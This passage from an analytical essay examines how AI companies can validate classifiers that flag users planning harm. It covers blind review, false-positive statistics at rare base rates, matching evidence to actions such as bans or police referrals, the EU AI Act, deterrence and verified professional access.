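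Desai and colleagues note that weak agreement between benchmarks may mean that a concept like safety has several parts, rather than that the benchmarks are badly made. They tested general language models, not dedicated intent classifiers. Still, a company's high score on one safety benchmark is very weak evidence of how its system would do on other benchmarks with the same label, and weaker evidence of how it would do on the company's own users.

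### Eight requirements

The table turns these standards into requirements for an intent classifier.

| Requirement | How to test it |
|---|---|
| A stated target | People outside the team can sort example cases using the written definition |
| An independent outcome | The company compares flags with evidence that doesn't come from the classifier or from anyone who saw its verdict |
| Blind review | Reviewers judge a shuffled mix of flagged and randomly drawn unflagged cases |
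| Agreement between reviewers | Two reviewers judge the same cases separately |
| Error rates by group and language | The company reports a false positive rate for each, with its uncertainty |
| Predictive value at the live base rate | Reviewers follow up a random sample of real flags |
| Retesting | The company repeats the tests whenever the model, prompt, cut-off or user population changes |
| Outside audit | An auditor draws the sample, sees the raw records and publishes the result |

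A company has to choose whether its classifier targets the harmfulness of the content, the aim of one request, a person's settled intent or their future conduct. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a framework in which researchers turn a vague background concept into a precise one before they design the measurement. For example, a company could replace the background concept "malicious" with "the user has described a plan to injure an identifiable person", which is precise enough that two people can apply it to the same case and see whether they disagree.

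The second requirement is easy to break by accident. Wang and colleagues describe a Facebook system for predicting suicide risk whose target was whether someone "was assessed to be at high risk", not whether the person attempted suicide. A classifier could predict such assessments perfectly and repeat every mistake in them. An AI company creates much the same problem if it counts a flag as correct because a reviewer who saw the flag agreed with it.

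The right outcome to test a classifier against depends on the kind of intent it is meant to detect. Specialists can judge whether an answer would have helped someone make a weapon. For fraud, a company may have complaints from victims or records of reversed payments. For planned violence, it needs to know what the police found, or whether the user sent threats elsewhere.

Blind review avoids a mistake made in the 2011 airport study, where officers knew how each passenger had been chosen. PCAST gives a more serious example, in which examiners wrongly matched a man's fingerprint to a terrorist bombing in Spain, partly because of confirmation bias. But hiding the classifier's verdict may not be enough. Most randomly drawn chats are about recipes or homework, so reviewers can guess that a chat about guns was flagged. The company should add some unflagged chats about guns to the review.

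A high rate of agreement between reviewers can be meaningless when danger is rare. Two reviewers who each called a random 1% of cases dangerous would agree about 98% of the time, nearly always on harmless cases. A better measure is how often both call a case dangerous when at least one does, which would be about 0.5% for these reviewers.

"Unclear" verdicts can also distort the results. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 flags and judge 60 correct, 40 wrong and 900 unclear. The company could truthfully say that 60% of the flags with a clear verdict were correct, or that it had confirmed 6% of all flags. It should publish all three counts.

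Wang and colleagues show why the base rate has to be measured in live use. The Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use to help decide whom to detain before trial, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the original data, so its thresholds led them to detain too many people.

Hundreds of US hospitals used a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its developer, Epic, estimated that the tool would rank a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. A 2021 study estimated 63%, where guessing would give 50%. This gap is a good reason to retest a classifier in every new setting, and to let outsiders do it.

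One outside audit of a classifier may not be enough. PCAST found only one well-designed study of firearms analysis, with an estimated false positive rate of 1 in 66, and concluded that the method fell short of foundational validity until another study replicated the result. Auditors can publish a classifier's error rates without revealing the cues it uses, so protecting the cues is a poor reason to withhold the error rates.

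### How many harmless cases a test needs

A company may want to show that its classifier almost never flags innocent people. Suppose the true false positive rate is f and the company tests n harmless accounts. If the results are independent, the chance of no false flags at all is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no false flags satisfies

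(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So a company that finds no false flags in n harmless cases can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. For 100 cases, PCAST gives an upper limit of 3%.

In the earlier worked example, one account in 100,000 belonged to someone planning violence. A classifier that caught 90% of planners would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for roughly half of its flags to be right. To show that the rate is lower than this, the company has to test about 300,000 harmless accounts with no false flags. If there are any false flags, it needs a larger sample.

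| False flags found | Harmless accounts needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 3 | 775,000 |
| 10 | 1.7 million |

Even a good classifier can easily fail the smallest test. If its true false-positive rate is 1 in 200,000, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 accounts without a false flag, but about a 76% chance of producing ten or fewer in 1.7 million.

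Since nearly every account on a large AI service is harmless, reviewers can check just the ones the classifier flags. Deciding whether each flag is right is harder, because a reviewer who mistakes a novelist for someone planning harm will record a false positive as a correct flag.

The accounts also have to be independent. If 300,000 conversations come from only 3,000 users, they are much weaker evidence than if each came from a different user. iBorderCtrl had the same problem, with thousands of video snippets from 32 people.

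Estimating a separate error rate for each language takes far more data. If 1% of users write in a particular language, a random sample of 300,000 accounts includes about 3,000 of them. If none of those were falsely flagged, that would show only that the false-flag rate for that language is below 1 in 1,000, a limit 100 times weaker than the one for the whole sample. The company can solve this by sampling more accounts in that language.

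Testing for errors by ethnicity is harder, because a company may not know its users' ethnicity and the law protects such data. A 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act extended the legal basis for processing data to detect certain biases, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Why sensitivity is harder to establish

Measuring a classifier's sensitivity requires confirmed planners, and estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within eight percentage points requires about 100 of them. If one account in 100,000 belongs to a planner, a random sample of 300,000 accounts would contain about three. To find 100, a company would have to investigate ten million accounts thoroughly, and its investigators would have to recognise every planner among them.

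There are too few known attackers to fill the gap in labelled cases. Seeded test cases have known answers, but their writers are only pretending to plan an attack.

A better method is to sample most heavily where missed cases are most likely. In the worked example, the classifier caught 900 planners and missed 100 among 99.9 million unflagged accounts. Suppose that 60 of those 100 are among the 100,000 accounts that scored just below the cut-off. If reviewers check a random tenth of these accounts, they should find about six planners, which they would multiply by ten to estimate 60.

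But the other 40 planners are scattered among 99.8 million accounts, and checking 10,000 of those would almost certainly find none. The company would then estimate the classifier's sensitivity at 900 out of 960, or 94%, when it is really 90%. The error would be much larger if most planners wrote nothing that the classifier scored highly. This kind of sampling therefore gives only a minimum for the number of people a classifier misses.

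### Matching the evidence to the action

The APA accepts that the evidence a test needs may depend on the stakes. PCAST similarly accepts that detectives can follow leads from exploratory methods, but it sets a higher standard for evidence used to convict someone. An AI company can apply the same principle by requiring stronger evidence for actions that have more serious consequences for users.

| Action | What the company has to show | Suitable evidence |
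|---|---|---|
| Give a more cautious answer | The full answer could do serious harm | Specialists' ratings of the content, and false positive rates on live traffic |
| Send the account to a reviewer | Flagged accounts break the rules more often than others | A blind comparison with unflagged accounts |
| Ban the account | This user broke a stated rule | The messages themselves, a second reviewer's agreement and rechecks of randomly chosen bans |
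| Refer the user to the police | This person may soon hurt somebody | Specific statements or acts, checks outside the chat where possible, and police findings on earlier referrals |

Under the cost threshold described earlier, a company acts on a flag only if the flag is likely enough to be correct. According to the table, the company also needs evidence of that likelihood, and a benchmark score can't provide it for a ban or a referral.

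An accurate prediction doesn't show that a particular response to it helps. APA gives the example of a school district that keeps children with low scores on a readiness test out of kindergarten. The test may correctly predict which children would struggle there, but those children might also gain the most from going. Similarly, a company could correctly identify a teenager as suicidal and violent, but calling the parents might still be better than calling the police. To find out, the company would have to compare what happened after each response.

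### What EU law says

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, so a classifier that reads an account's history probably counts as profiling.

The ban doesn't cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives the example of a police investigation into suspects who had discussed buying arms in dark web chat groups. A written threat to a named person could probably count as such a fact too, but a score based on a user's age, nationality and interests could not.

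The prohibition can apply to private companies, but the Commission limits this mainly to those that do police work, act on behalf of the police or have a legal duty to assess the risk of particular crimes. It generally exempts a company that profiles customers for its own operations and safety without trying to predict a specific offence. The prohibition therefore doesn't seem to cover banning users who break the rules.

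A classifier built to choose people for police referral is closer to being banned, because its purpose is to predict crime. If an EU country required AI companies to assess their users for planned violence, the ban could apply to those companies, as it can to banks when they screen for money laundering. To comply, the companies would need verifiable facts and a real human assessment.

The European Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, describes these guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

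The Act's rules on emotion recognition cover systems that infer "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing. A company that inferred anger or malice from a user's voice or keystroke timing would therefore be covered. The Commission says that analysing the content of written text doesn't count, so the rules exclude intent classifiers that use only what users write.

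The ban on emotion recognition applies only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It doesn't cover an airport kiosk that analyses travellers' voices, although the kiosk could still be a high-risk system.

High-risk systems must meet requirements for human oversight, data quality and other matters. Under the 2026 amendment, these duties will apply to many such systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, Orrick reports. The postponement covers emotion recognition (Paul, Weiss, *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*) and AI used in law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A text classifier that an AI company runs for its own moderation probably belongs to neither group, but one that it runs on behalf of the police might belong to one of them.

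So the Act sets no specific accuracy standard for most text-based intent classifiers. Data protection law still applies to them, and the Act's ban on social scoring could apply if a company punished users out of proportion to what they had done.

### Can anyone validate a classifier for very rare harms?

For mass attacks, a company largely cannot meet the sensitivity requirement, because there will never be enough attackers to test against. But it can still measure false positives, reviewer agreement and differences between languages without finding a single attacker.

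A company can also learn how often its referrals are right. OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in three months. If the police reported back on 200 cases and confirmed a serious danger in half, the true share would probably lie between 43% and 57%. With only 20 cases, the range would be 27% to 73%. A large company could therefore get a useful estimate within months, though a police finding of serious danger would still be a proxy for an attack that may never have happened.

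An AI company should claim only what it has tested. If police found a credible threat in half of its referrals, it could report that, but not claim that its classifier catches most attackers.

PCAST rejected some practitioners' argument that courts should keep admitting bite-mark evidence because excluding it could make convictions harder. It said the solution was to develop valid methods, not to admit invalid ones. The same answer applies to the argument that the danger from AI misuse is too great to wait for evidence that a classifier works. An AI company has an easier choice than a court, since it can use an unproven classifier to select accounts for human review while it gathers that evidence. It can also act on an explicit threat without a validated classifier, because a reviewer can read the threat.

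### Might screening deter people anyway?

Another objection is that screening may prevent attacks by deterring people, even if it rarely identifies an attacker. This is plausible, and the National Research Council thought that polygraphs had some deterrent value. But the APA holds that anyone who claims a wider benefit for a test must provide evidence of it.

An AI company could test the claim by showing a prominent notice about safety monitoring to a random half of its users. If those users then made fewer dangerous requests than the rest, the notice had some effect. The company still couldn't tell whether users had given up their plans, hidden them better or moved to another chatbot. It should also check whether the notice stopped people in distress from asking for help.

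The experiment would test whether the notice deters planners, not whether the classifier is accurate. Successful deterrence would make each flag less likely to be correct. If half of the 1,000 planners in the worked example gave up, the classifier would flag 450 planners instead of 900, along with the same number of innocent people, about 100,000. The share of correct flags would fall from 0.9% to about 0.45%, and it would fall further if the remaining planners learned to avoid suspicious phrases. Wang and colleagues list such strategic behaviour among the seven flaws they identify.

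### Checking who someone is instead

For some dangerous information, a company can avoid most guesses about intent by giving the full answer only to verified professionals. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of one underlying model, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The general version can still give everyone else a safe partial answer, as in OpenAI's safe-completions.

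An applicant's professional need for information is easier to check than their intent. A company can confirm that a laboratory exists, that it employs the applicant and that its work requires the information. These facts come from outside the chat, so a well-written cover story isn't enough to get access. If a verified user later does something alarming, the company knows whom to ask about it.

A real job doesn't prove good intentions. The FBI vets its agents carefully and still employed a major spy. A malicious employee could misuse access, or an outsider could steal a password. Verified access therefore needs monitoring too, but there are far fewer people to monitor, and their employers can help explain strange requests.

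The scheme produces its own false positives when it denies access to honest people. Independent security researchers, students and scientists at little-known institutions may do legitimate work without having an employer the company recognises. A company should publish how many applications it rejects, by country and type of applicant, and let people appeal.

To test how often reviewers wrongly approve malicious applicants, the company can submit fake applications, much as researchers sent mock passengers through airports. If reviewers reject all 60 fakes, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of similar fakes would get through. This takes far less effort than finding 100 real attackers, although a determined criminal may prepare a better application than the testers did.

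Verified access works best when the danger comes from specialist knowledge that few people need. It does little to stop someone who is planning a shooting or stalking a former partner, because that person can do a lot of harm with maps, timetables and other information that a company can't reasonably keep from the public.
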